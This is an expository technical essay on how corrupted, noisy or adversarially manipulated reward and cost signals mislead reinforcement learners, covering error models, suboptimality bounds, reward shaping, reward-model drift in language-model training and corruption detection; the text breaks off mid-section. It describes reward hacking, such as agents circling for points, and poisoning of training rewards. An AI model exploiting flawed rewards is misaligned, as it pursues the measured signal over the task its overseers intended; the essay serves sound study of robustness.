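# How far corrupted rewards can push policy-gradient learning from the optimal policy

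## Costs, policies and four kinds of corruption

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acts by trial and error, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to improve the total. The number is called a reward if more is better and a cost if less is better. The learner needs no worked examples of good behaviour, but it does need the number to be right. The number comes from a sensor, a person or another program, any of which can be wrong.

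Suppose a warehouse robot turns the same corner all day. It can turn wide, at a cost of 0.4 in time and energy, or tight, at a cost of 0.7, because the tight turn strains a wheel joint. The robot's only fault is that the gauge on that joint has drifted, so the tight turn's cost now reads 0.3. Trained on these readings, the robot will settle on the tight turn and incur an extra true cost of 0.3 at every corner. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, count this kind of fault among the ordinary sources of error, because temperature and lighting affect a robot's sensors, which then send back noisy rewards.

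The learned policy's loss might stay in proportion to the error in the measured costs. Or training might turn a small or rare error into a large loss, because the learner keeps moving towards whatever has a low measured cost.

### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses a finite version, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward r(s,a), a distribution ρ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives each later step less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot's problem has one state (at the corner) and two actions.

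A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. Its value from state s is the expected discounted return when the learner starts at s₀ = s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on sum to 10. This sum, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the learner first takes action a in state s and then follows π.

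A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, r = −c, so the long-run cost of a policy is −V^π and any theorem about rewards can be restated for costs, and vice versa. Some papers keep rewards between 0 and 1 and others minimise costs. These conventions are compatible because adding a constant to every reward shifts the value of every policy equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. When the signal is corrupted, the learner receives c̃(s,a) instead of the true cost c(s,a), and the error is e = c̃ − c. A negative error means that the cost is under-reported or, equivalently, that the reward is over-reported. For the tight turn, e = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

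The suboptimality gap is the true long-run cost of the learned policy minus that of the best policy. Both terms use c, not c̃, so the learner cannot compute the gap from its own data. Always turning wide costs 0.4 × 10 = 4 and always turning tight costs 7, so the gap is 3. If the gauge had shown 0.5 for the tight turn, half the error, the wide turn would still have looked better and the gap would have been zero, because an error does harm only if it changes which behaviour looks best.

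It also matters where the error sits. The visitation distribution of a policy records how often the policy reaches each state, with earlier visits counting for more:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

Multiplying by π(a|s) gives the same distribution over state-action pairs. A policy's long-run cost is the effective horizon times its average cost under this distribution, so corruption shifts the apparent long-run cost by exactly the effective horizon times the average error over the pairs the policy visits. The gauge reads 0.4 too low on each tight turn, so if a robot turns tight one time in a hundred, its apparent long-run cost is 10 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.04 below the true one. If the robot always turns tight, the gap is 4, because the same error occurs at every step.

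### Where the observed cost enters the gradient

A policy-gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters θ and moves them along an estimated slope of the expected return. Agarwal and colleagues state the slope as

∇V^π(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇log π(a|s) · Q^π(s,a) ]

where s follows the visitation distribution from s₀ and a follows the policy. The expectation means that the learner can estimate the slope by running its own policy and averaging over what happens. The factor ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. Q^π(s,a) weights that direction by how good the consequences of the action are, and 1/(1−γ) sets the overall scale.

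The cost appears only inside Q^π. With a corrupted signal, the learner estimates Q̃^π, the discounted sum of −c̃. Everything else in the formula stays correct, because the robot is still at the corner and still turns. But through Q̃^π, an error at one step also changes the credit given to the actions that led to it. If the error shifts the policy, it also shifts later data, because the learner draws its next batch from the updated policy.

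Much of the theory uses the softmax policy, which keeps one parameter θ(s,a) for each state and action and sets

π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b)

The slope with respect to θ(s,a) is then d^π(s) · π(a|s) · A^π(s,a) / (1−γ). Here A^π = Q^π − V^π is the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in that state. Suppose the robot starts with even odds. On the true costs, the slope for the tight turn is 10 × 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.75, so training makes the tight turn rarer. On the readings, it is 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = +0.25, so training makes the tight turn more common, though with a weaker push. If the robot had started out turning tight only one time in a thousand, the wrong push would have been about 0.001. The slope contains the factor π(a|s), so plain gradient ascent responds slowly to an error on an action the policy rarely takes.

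The natural policy gradient (NPG) removes that brake. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes instead of how much the parameters change, and for softmax policies Agarwal and colleagues show that its update multiplies each probability by an exponential:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( η A^π(s,a) / (1−γ) )

with step size η. Neither the visitation distribution nor π(a|s) scales the exponent. With η = 0.1 the readings multiply the odds of a tight turn by e^0.1, about 1.1, at every update. From even odds, 50 updates bring the tight turn to 99.3%. From one in a thousand it takes about 70 updates to reach even odds, and then the same 50 again.

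Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and no corruption, NPG comes within any chosen distance x of the optimum in at most 2/((1−γ)²x) updates, a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. This makes NPG useful for studying corruption. If a fixed error replaces c with c̃, exact NPG converges just as reliably to the best policy for c̃, so the remaining gap comes from the error and not from poor optimisation.

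Real learners have to estimate Q from samples. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version in which the learner fits a linear function of features φ(s,a) to sampled returns by least squares, then uses the fitted values in the exponent. Corrupted rewards make some of the regression targets wrong. Where several situations share features, one wrong target can distort the estimate for all of them.

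### Four models of corruption

Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 "no free lunch" theorem by Everitt and co-authors, which shows that every learner can be misled if nothing is assumed about how the reward is corrupted. Proving a guarantee therefore requires some limit on the errors. The four models below all concern the cost signal, and each limits something different. Altered observations and altered actions are different threats, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies separately.

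The **uniform bound** limits the error for every state and action: |c̃(s,a) − c(s,a)| ≤ δ. With δ = 0.05, a turn that costs 0.40 may read anything from 0.35 to 0.45, and the reading may be wrong every time. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) analyzes the effect on Q-learning, a method that estimates the best policy's Q-function directly. The limit that Q-learning converges to moves by at most δ/(1−γ), which is 0.5 when δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. A corresponding ceiling on the suboptimality gap is 2δ/(1−γ). The robot's gauge fits this model with δ = 0.4.

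The **corrupted fraction** limits how often errors occur but does not limit their size. Zhang and colleagues let an adversary alter at most εK of K training episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, he may alter 100 of them, and within those 100 he may change any reward or next state at any step. He knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and he sees the state, the action and the true reward before he decides. He can therefore target rare actions. If the robot tries the tight turn in only 1% of episodes, an adversary with ε = 0.01 can falsify everything the robot learns about tight turns while leaving the other 99% of episodes clean.

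The **corruption budget** C limits the total amount of corruption over training. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, assign each round an amount of corruption, at least as large as the biggest change to any policy's expected reward in that round, and add up the amounts. For one-step episodes, a budget of 50 over 10,000 episodes would allow an error of 1 in each of 50 episodes, 0.1 in each of 500, or 0.005 in all of them. Papers measure C in different units, which makes their results hard to compare. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) defines C as the number of corruptions, so in the same three cases C would be 50, 500 and 10,000. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the count and replaced it with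 magnitudes.

Work on budgets usually measures regret, the sum of the suboptimality gaps over all training episodes. When the states and actions form a finite table, Wei and colleagues reach a regret of about √T + C in T episodes, leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. (Their base algorithms are not policy gradients.) With C = 50, this gives an average regret per episode of 0.015 at T = 10,000 and 0.001 at T = 1,000,000, so the effect of a fixed budget becomes negligible with enough clean data. The effect of corrupting a constant fraction of episodes persists, because C then grows in proportion to T. The effect of the drifting gauge also persists, because it uses as much as 0.4 of the budget in every episode for as long as the robot trains, so a guarantee in terms of C is of little use there.

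**Random flips** reverse a two-valued reward, right or wrong, with fixed probabilities. Wang and colleagues use one rate for each direction, and a table of probabilities (a confusion matrix) when the reward has more than two levels. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A policy that is right 60% of the time then has an average observed reward of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and one that is right 80% of the time has 0.66. The errors shrink the true difference of 0.20 to 0.14, by a factor of 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, known as Youden's index. As long as the index is positive, the better policy still scores higher. At zero the grades carry no information, and below zero the worse policy scores higher. Graders of language-model answers, known as verifiers, make both kinds of mistake, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the same factor for the training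 signal in that setting.

Flips are also the easiest of these errors to correct. If the learner knows the rates, it can replace an observed 1 by 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and an observed 0 by −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14, which makes the average reward exactly correct for both right and wrong answers. The correction adds noise, and in the bound of Wang and colleagues the variance of the corrected reward grows with the inverse square of Youden's index. The correction also depends on the rates being the same everywhere. If a grader wrongly accepts 10% of answers overall but accepts every wrong answer written in one particular style, a policy can learn to exploit that error, and the flip model does not describe it.

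### Timing, range and intent

Each of these models leaves open whether the corruption is fixed or adaptive. Huang and Zhu study falsifications they call stealthy, which give the same state and action the same false cost every time. The learner then faces a consistent but wrong problem, and Q-learning converges to its solution without any sign of trouble. An adaptive adversary reacts to what the learner does. Wei and colleagues let the adversary use the history up to the previous round. Chen and colleagues distinguish an adversary who must commit before seeing the learner's chosen policy from a "cheated" one who decides afterwards. When the adversary alters only rewards, their guarantee contains the term C in the first case and C² in the second. For a corruption budget C of 50, these terms are 50 and 2,500, leaving out constants. These are upper bounds for two different algorithms, so the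 contrast may overstate how much the adversary gains by seeing the policy first.

The allowed range of readings matters most when errors are rare. Suppose an adversary can alter one reading in a hundred of the tight turn, whose true cost is 0.7. If readings must lie between 0 and 1, the lowest average the adversary can produce is 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, which is still clearly higher than the wide turn's cost. If any number is allowed, a reading of −39.3 one time in a hundred pulls the average down to 0.3, the same average the broken gauge produced by being wrong every time. A learner that knows the legitimate range can clip such readings back into it, and Wei and colleagues note that for linear contextual bandits, a simpler one-step problem, this essentially turns the unbounded case into the bounded one. Clipping is harder to justify when uncorrupted rewards have no known limits, as Zhang and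 colleagues allow.

Costs can be corrupted deliberately or by accident. Huang and Zhu give the example of a vehicle whose cost depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who spoofs the GPS signal corrupts the cost without touching the learner. They also cite a program trained on a boat-racing game, which, without any attack, circled a small lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. A worst-case bound covers both cases because it does not depend on motive. For an innocent fault, such a bound may be far too pessimistic, because a drifting gauge's errors are not aimed at the one manoeuvre where they would do the most harm. But a learner that keeps trying actions and shifting probability towards those with the lowest measured cost may find that manoeuvre anyway.

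## The loss from optimising a slightly wrong cost

Suppose a learner solves the corrupted problem perfectly, as exact NPG does in the limit. Let L(π) be the true long-run cost of a policy π, and L̃(π) its measured long-run cost. The learner finds the policy π̂ that minimises L̃, while the optimal policy π* minimises L, so the suboptimality gap is L(π̂) − L(π*). If a learner instead stops at a policy whose measured cost is x above the minimum, every upper bound below increases by x.

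### A small error everywhere

Under the uniform bound, no reading is off by more than δ, so the measured and true long-run costs of a policy differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ). This holds for every policy because false readings do not change which states a given policy visits.

The gap follows in three steps. The true cost of π̂ is at most δ/(1−γ) above its measured cost. Its measured cost is no higher than that of π*, since the learner chose π̂ for having the lowest. And the measured cost of π* is at most δ/(1−γ) above its true cost. Therefore

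L(π̂) − L(π*) ≤ 2δ/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2. If costs lie between 0 and 1, long-run costs lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 1% of the range in every reading raises the long-run cost by at most 2% of its range. A longer horizon increases the bound and the range of long-run costs by the same factor, so the loss per step is still at most 2δ.

The percentage is less reassuring when true rewards are sparse. Suppose a robot's only true reward is 1, received once for driving to a charging station one step away. If each idle step is measured as 0.01 instead of 0, and reaching the station as 0.99 instead of 1, then idling forever has a measured value of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the robot never drives to the station. The gap is 1, which is well within the ceiling but equals all the true reward available in the task.

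No lower ceiling is possible if δ is all we know about the errors. Suppose one state has two actions with true costs of 0.500 and 0.519, measured as 0.510 and 0.509. Neither measurement is off by more than 0.01, but the second action now appears to have the lower cost, so the learner takes it at every step and the gap over 100 steps is 0.019 × 100 = 1.9. If the true costs differ by 0.01999, the gap can reach 1.999, just under the ceiling of 2. The warehouse robot's gap is 3, well below its ceiling of 2 × 0.4 × 10 = 8, because its gauge misreads only one of the two turns and the true costs of the turns differ by only 0.3.

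Small errors may also leave the optimal policy unchanged. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, prove that corruption moves the optimal Q-values, which Q-learning estimates, by at most δ/(1−γ). Their proof uses the fact that each Q-value is the immediate cost plus γ times the average optimal value at the next state. Corruption shifts the first term by at most δ and the second by at most γm, where m is the largest shift in any Q-value. So m ≤ δ + γm, which gives m ≤ δ/(1−γ). At worst, corruption raises the best action's Q-value by this amount and lowers another action's by the same amount. If the best action's Q-value is lower than every other action's by more than 2δ/(1−γ) in every state, the optimal policy stays the same and the gap is zero.

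This condition is often far too cautious. The wide turn is better than the tight turn by 0.3, so with γ = 0.9 the condition guarantees the right choice only for δ below 0.015. But even with δ = 0.14, the wide turn's cost would read lower, at worst 0.54 against 0.56 for the tight turn. Both turns bring the robot back to the same corner, so later errors affect them equally. The full 2δ/(1−γ) is needed when the actions lead to separate futures, as when the robot chooses between a warehouse where every cost reads too high and one where every cost reads too low.

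Huang and Zhu also note that Q-values favouring one policy can be arbitrarily close to Q-values favouring any other. If two actions are almost tied, a tiny error can switch the learner abruptly from one to the other. This switch adds little loss because nearly tied actions have nearly the same true cost, so a large change in behaviour is poor evidence of a large loss.

### Why optimisation finds under-reported costs

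The ceiling above treats every error as equally harmful, and it is possible to be more exact. Let Δ(π) = L̃(π) − L(π), the expected discounted sum of the errors along a policy. Substituting it into the gap gives

L(π̂) − L(π*) = [L̃(π̂) − L̃(π*)] + [Δ(π*) − Δ(π̂)]

The first bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the lowest measured cost. Dropping it leaves

L(π̂) − L(π*) ≤ Δ(π*) − Δ(π̂)

The gap is at most the summed error along the optimal policy minus the summed error along the learned one. For the warehouse robot, the reading for the wide turn is correct, so Δ(π*) = 0. The reading for the tight turn is 0.4 too low at every step, so over an effective horizon of 10, Δ(π̂) = −4 and the bound is 4. The actual gap is 3, which is 1 below the bound because tight turning looks better on the readings by 0.1 per turn, or 1 over the same horizon.

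Errors can do harm here only if they overstate costs along the best policy or understate costs along the learned one. Overstating the cost of a bad manoeuvre is harmless, and may even help. The learner cannot tell whether a reading is low because the true cost is low or because of an error. It minimises the true cost plus the error, L(π) + Δ(π), so between two policies with the same true cost it chooses the one whose cost the readings understate more. It will also choose a policy with a higher true cost if the error more than makes up the difference.

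Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this inequality for any choice made by optimising an imperfect score. Stated in terms of costs, their bound has two parts. The first is small if there is at least one good option whose cost the score does not greatly overstate. The second is the largest amount by which the score understates the cost of any option, so a single badly understated option makes it large, however accurate the score is elsewhere. They study a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded data, so the errors they consider come from limited data rather than sabotage, but the inequality holds for both.

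This can happen even when the errors are unbiased. Suppose one policy has a true long-run cost of 10 and its rivals all have 12, and each measured cost is off by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Against a single rival, the learner chooses wrongly about 8% of the time. Against 1,000 rivals with equally large but independent errors, the lowest measured cost among the rivals will be around 8.8, and the learner chooses wrongly nearly nine times in ten. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. In a real task, many policies share most of their states and actions, so their errors are correlated and the effective number of rivals is smaller than the number of rival policies.

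Buckman and colleagues argue that learners that take their data at face value will typically come close to the worst case on real problems. They reason that in most tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. Some of those policies will look much better than they are, and because good policies are rare, the one the learner selects is probably bad. The premises are plausible, but the argument is not a theorem. They support it with earlier work on deep reinforcement learning, which often found overestimated values and poor performance together. The argument applies to corrupted costs only if the corruption, like scarce data, makes many bad policies look much better than they are, which a single drifting gauge might not do.

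### Large alterations that do no harm

The inequality also implies that some errors are harmless at any size. If Δ(π) is the same for every policy, the right-hand side is zero, and the best policy under the readings is also the best under the true costs. Adding a constant to every cost is one example. A less obvious one comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner through a task whose real reward comes late.

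*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on every step from state s to state s′, where the potential function Φ gives each state a number. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards along a run, the potential of each state after the first is added on arrival and subtracted with the same weight on departure. The sum is therefore −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This does not depend on the policy, so the best policy stays the same however large the potentials are.

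Without the cancellation, a bonus can reward the learner for going back and forth. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on this result, gives the example of a bicycle rider who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at a goal. A designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal to speed up learning. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the rider gains a point by going forward and back, and without discounting can do so forever. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal gives the same bonus but takes it back on the return. A step back then loses 4 points, so the round trip loses 2, as it would with no bonus. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It drove in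 circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The alteration can reverse the sign of the true reward. In a grid world that Klassen describes, each move costs 1 point and succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, an estimate of the total reward the learner will receive on the way to the goal. A successful move towards the goal changes the reward from −1 to −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a move away changes it to −2.25. Under the uniform bound this counts as severe corruption, because the errors are larger in size than the true reward. Yet optimal policies remain optimal and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, because the alteration shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount.

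Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. The extra rewards therefore act as a different first guess, which can speed up or slow down learning but which enough training will correct. The cancellation also requires the run to continue indefinitely or end at a state with a fixed potential. If the designer cuts episodes off after T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, and the learner can gain reward by being in a high-potential state at step T.

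Ng and colleagues show that potentials, together with multiplying all rewards by a positive number, are the only alterations that are safe without further assumptions about the environment. Other alterations are safe in particular environments. For example, over-reporting the cost of the tight turn is safe for the warehouse robot but would mislead a robot for which the tight turn is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

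### A small average error

People who fit a cost model to data rarely know its largest error. They can measure its average error on similar data, but this gives a much weaker guarantee.

Suppose a cost model is exact except for one manoeuvre, which makes up 0.001 of the data. Its true cost is 1 but the model predicts 0, so the model's average error is 0.001. If the error were at most 0.001 everywhere, the gap between the learned policy and the optimal one could not exceed 0.2 with γ = 0.99. But the learner performs the manoeuvre at every step, because the model assigns it no cost. If the best alternative costs 0.1 per step, the gap is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is 450 times that bound. The average error was small because the manoeuvre was rare in the original data, and it no longer describes the model's accuracy on the data the learned policy produces.

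The missing quantity is a coverage factor. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the data that consists of action a in state s, and let d^π(s,a) be the visitation distribution of a policy over state-action pairs. Define K(π) as the largest value of the ratio d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a). A policy visits no pair more than K(π) times as often as the data do, so the average size of the error along the policy is at most K(π) times the average ē over the data. Putting this into the exploitation inequality gives

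L(π̂) − L(π*) ≤ [K(π*) + K(π̂)] · ē / (1−γ)

In the example, K(π̂) is 1/0.001 = 1,000. If the best alternative makes up half of the data, K(π*) is 2 and the bound is 1,002 × 0.001 × 100 = 100.2. This bound is correct but useless, because long-run costs already lie between 0 and 100.

The factor is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data never contain. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns training on a mixture of recorded and fresh behaviour, avoids this by choosing a cut-off for the ratio. The policy's average error is then at most the average error on the training data multiplied by the cut-off, plus a term for the share of the policy's behaviour beyond the cut-off. If no error exceeds 1, a policy that spends 2% of its time beyond the cut-off adds at most 0.02 per step to the average error. The policy in the example spends all of its time beyond any reasonable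 cut-off.

A designer can make the coverage factor K(π*) small by including demonstrations of good behaviour in the data. The other factor, K(π̂), is harder to control because it depends on which policy the learner ends up with, and nobody knows that in advance. A guarantee therefore needs either data on every policy the learner might choose or a limit, usually imposed by regularisation, on how far the learner may move from the data. Buckman and colleagues point to examples in which a learner does badly despite almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy, because those data do not cover the alternatives that mistakenly look better.

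The same problem arises when language models are trained on human preferences, where the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgements of answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the reward model learns from answers written by the starting policy and then scores a policy that drifts further away with each update. Its method refits the reward model every few updates, giving more weight to old answers that the current policy would now be likely to write. The weight is a ratio of the same kind as in the coverage factor. This improved on the baseline methods in summarisation and chatbot experiments. However, if the new policy favours an answer type that made up one in a thousand of the old answers, the refit relies on that small sample, and reweighting cannot help with an answer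 type that was absent.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) judges a reward model by how well the policy optimised against it performs, because ordinary prediction error does not measure how useful the model is for policy optimisation.

Best-of-N sampling controls the factor directly by drawing N answers from a fixed model and returning the one with the highest measured reward. This can make any answer at most N times as likely as before, so K(π̂) is at most N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a guarantee for the method once N exceeds the coverage factor of the desired policy by a logarithmic margin, because with fewer draws a good answer may never appear. But more draws also give more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, the loss scales at best as the two-thirds power of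 the reward model's root-mean-square error. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 then allows a loss of about 0.01.

### When nothing limits the errors

All of these upper bounds assume some known connection between the observed and true rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines the case where no such connection is known. Its model has finitely many states, the true rewards take evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the observed reward depends only on the state and the true reward there. If every reward function and every such corruption is possible, the paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that any learner's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

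The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption reverses the change. The readings are the same in both worlds, so the learner behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor shows the maximum when it stands in the shower. The water may have short-circuited the sensor, but the readings are equally consistent with the shower reward being correct and the reward for baking cakes being false.

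They do not find this surprising, since a world in which any corruption is possible has no link between reading and reward. Their second theorem makes assumptions that should help the learner. At most q states give false readings, the learner can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Two corrupt states are still enough for near-total failure, when the state with the highest reading has the lowest true reward and a state with the lowest reading has the highest. If n states might be corrupt, the long-run loss per step is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 when n = 100. So a learner can lose 99% of the achievable reward when 2% of the states give false readings. A Bayesian learner that knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true rewards can fail just as badly, because it has no evidence about which two states give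 false readings.

The two false readings do so much damage because the learner goes to the state with the highest reading and stays there. Everitt and colleagues show that a learner that instead picks at random among the states with high readings would lose at most about 0.26 per step in the same example.

Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a uniform bound but rejected it because all of their motivating examples violate it. In the shower example, and in the boat race where the program circled for points, the observed reward is high and the true reward is near zero. δ is then close to 1, so the ceiling 2δ/(1−γ) is about twice the full range of long-run costs, and every policy falls within it. I think a uniform bound is reasonable for the errors of a worn gauge, but not for a reward that the learner can obtain without doing the task.

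The learner can overcome false rewards if it has the right kind of extra information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other reading to check an overstated reward against. Everitt and colleagues study "decoupled" feedback, in which the learner can observe the reward of one state while in another. For example, the house robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is any good. Suppose again that readings are false in at most q states, where q now counts the states from which the learner observes. The learner can then work out every true reward if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q different places. With more than 2q places, a majority vote gives the true reward, since at most q of the readings are wrong. Once the learner knows the true rewards, its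 average loss per step tends to zero. The argument assumes that errors depend on where the learner observes from. If people misjudge the shower wherever the robot asks them, the majority will be wrong too.

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, get around the theorem without a second source of feedback by assuming a known distance between states that limits how much their true rewards can differ. They also assume that corrupt states are "spiky", meaning that each one's observed reward breaks this limit against the honest states more severely than any honest state's observed reward breaks it against all the states together. The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the limit and removes them from the top until the next state no longer conflicts with those that remain. Under these assumptions, it removes exactly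 the corrupt states. It then replaces each false reward with the lowest value that the honest neighbours allow. If some optimal policy avoids the corrupt states, any policy that is optimal for the repaired rewards is also optimal for the true ones.

Mancuso and colleagues tested this on two 25-cell grids with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. True rewards ranged from 6 to 10, but a few cells worth 6 gave a false reading of 11. On the first grid, PPO reached an average true return of 48 when trained on the false readings and 64 when trained on the true rewards. Adding the detection algorithm raised the return from the false readings to 64, but training took 57,000 episodes, compared with 31,410 on the true rewards. Without the algorithm, PPO took only 5,421 episodes to converge to its bad policy, which was simpler than the good one. On the second grid, the best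 route had to cross corrupt cells, so the optimality guarantee did not apply. The method still reached 64, with about twice as many episodes as training on the true rewards.

The experiments are small, and the designer must supply a suitable distance in advance. The method also depends on errors being different from neighbouring readings. If a gauge reads 0.4 too low on every tight turn in the building, neighbouring readings are consistent and the algorithm does not remove the error.

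## Gradient methods when every cost may be slightly wrong

The ceiling of 2δ/(1−γ) applies to a learner that has already found the best policy for one fixed set of wrong costs. A policy-gradient learner approaches such a policy in many small steps, and the errors may change between them. A technician might recalibrate the robot's gauge between batches of data, or an attacker might choose the errors for each batch after seeing the current policy. Suppose the uniform bound δ holds throughout.

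### How far the gradient moves

Under the uniform bound, each Q-value of a given policy is off by at most δ/(1−γ), and the policy-gradient formula multiplies this error by 1/(1−γ) and by the score vector, ∇log π(a|s). If no score vector is longer than G, then

‖∇L̃ − ∇L‖ ≤ Gδ/(1−γ)²

For a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, G is at most √2. With the robot's δ of 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 57, but at even odds the faulty gauge moves the robot's gradient by only 1.4. The bound is loose partly because it includes errors that raise the Q-values of all actions in a state equally. These errors cancel in the gradient because the score vectors in each state average to zero.

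The bound also treats the score vectors along a run as if they all pointed the same way. Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2022), in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, use the fact that score vectors at different steps are uncorrelated, so the typical length of their sum grows only as the square root of the number of steps. They show that if rewards are at most R in size, the gradient's length is at most GR/(1−γ)^1.5, where G now only needs to bound the root-mean-square length of the score vectors. The gradient is linear in the costs, so the gradient error is the gradient of a problem whose costs are the cost errors. Replacing R with δ bounds the gradient error by Gδ/(1−γ)^1.5, which is ten times smaller than the first bound when γ = 0.99.

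Sampling noise averages out over many updates, but the error from wrong costs may not. While the true gradient is much larger than this error, the learner still moves in roughly the right direction. When the true gradient is smaller, the error can determine the direction of the update, so the possible harm depends on how bad a policy can be when its true gradient is small.

### When a small gradient means a small gap

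The expected return is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, so a gradient near zero could in principle mark a poor policy. Agarwal and colleagues exclude this, under a condition, with a property called gradient domination. Their lemma concerns policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Let g(π) be the largest improvement that the gradient at π predicts for a move to any other policy. Then

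L(π) − L(π*) ≤ M · g(π) / (1−γ), where M = max over s of d^π*(s)/μ(s)

Here μ is the distribution of starting states used in training. M compares how often the optimal policy visits each state with how often training starts there.

The factor M appears because the gap and the gradient weight the same advantages differently. By the performance difference lemma, the gap is the effective horizon times the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions over the current policy, taken over the states the optimal policy visits. The gradient instead weights those advantages by how often the current policy visits each state. If the current policy almost never reaches a state that the optimal policy often visits, a large possible improvement there barely affects the gradient. Starting some runs in that state guarantees it a weight of at least (1−γ)μ(s) in the gradient, so its weight in the gap can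 be at most M/(1−γ) times as large.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example without such starts. A learner begins at one end of a chain of H + 2 states, and only the far end gives a reward. Each state has four actions, one of which leads forward, and the policy chooses it with a probability below 1/4. With H = 600, the exact gradient has a norm below 10⁻⁷¹, yet the gap is at least 75. A cost error of one part in a billion near the start would far outweigh the true gradient. But the learner would make no useful progress even with perfect costs, so the failure here comes from poor exploration.

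Bounding the gradient error first and then applying gradient domination gives a loose bound on the gap. A uniform error changes g(π) by at most 2δ/(1−γ)², so a learner that stops where the measured gradient indicates no improvement has a gap of at most 2Mδ/(1−γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and M = 1, its lowest possible value, this is 2,000δ. Applying gradient domination directly to the corrupted problem gives a much tighter bound. If the starting states used in training include every state and the measured gradient indicates no improvement, the policy is optimal for the costs as currently measured, so its gap is at most 2δ/(1−γ), or 20δ for γ = 0.9.

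So when the corruption is fixed, any convergence guarantee for clean costs still holds, with 2δ/(1−γ) added to the final gap. The number of updates needed to guarantee a given accuracy differs greatly between methods. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform starts, M is at most 100. The guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues for gradient ascent on the probabilities can then require about 2 × 10¹⁶ updates to come within 0.1 of the optimum, while their guarantee for exact NPG requires 2,000. The exact NPG guarantee does not depend on M because the visitation distribution does not scale the method's updates.

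### Errors that change between updates

If the errors change, the learner has no single wrong cost to minimise. Each update may improve the policy on the current cost readings but worsen it on the next ones. For exact tabular NPG, the upper bound still holds for the average gap over training.

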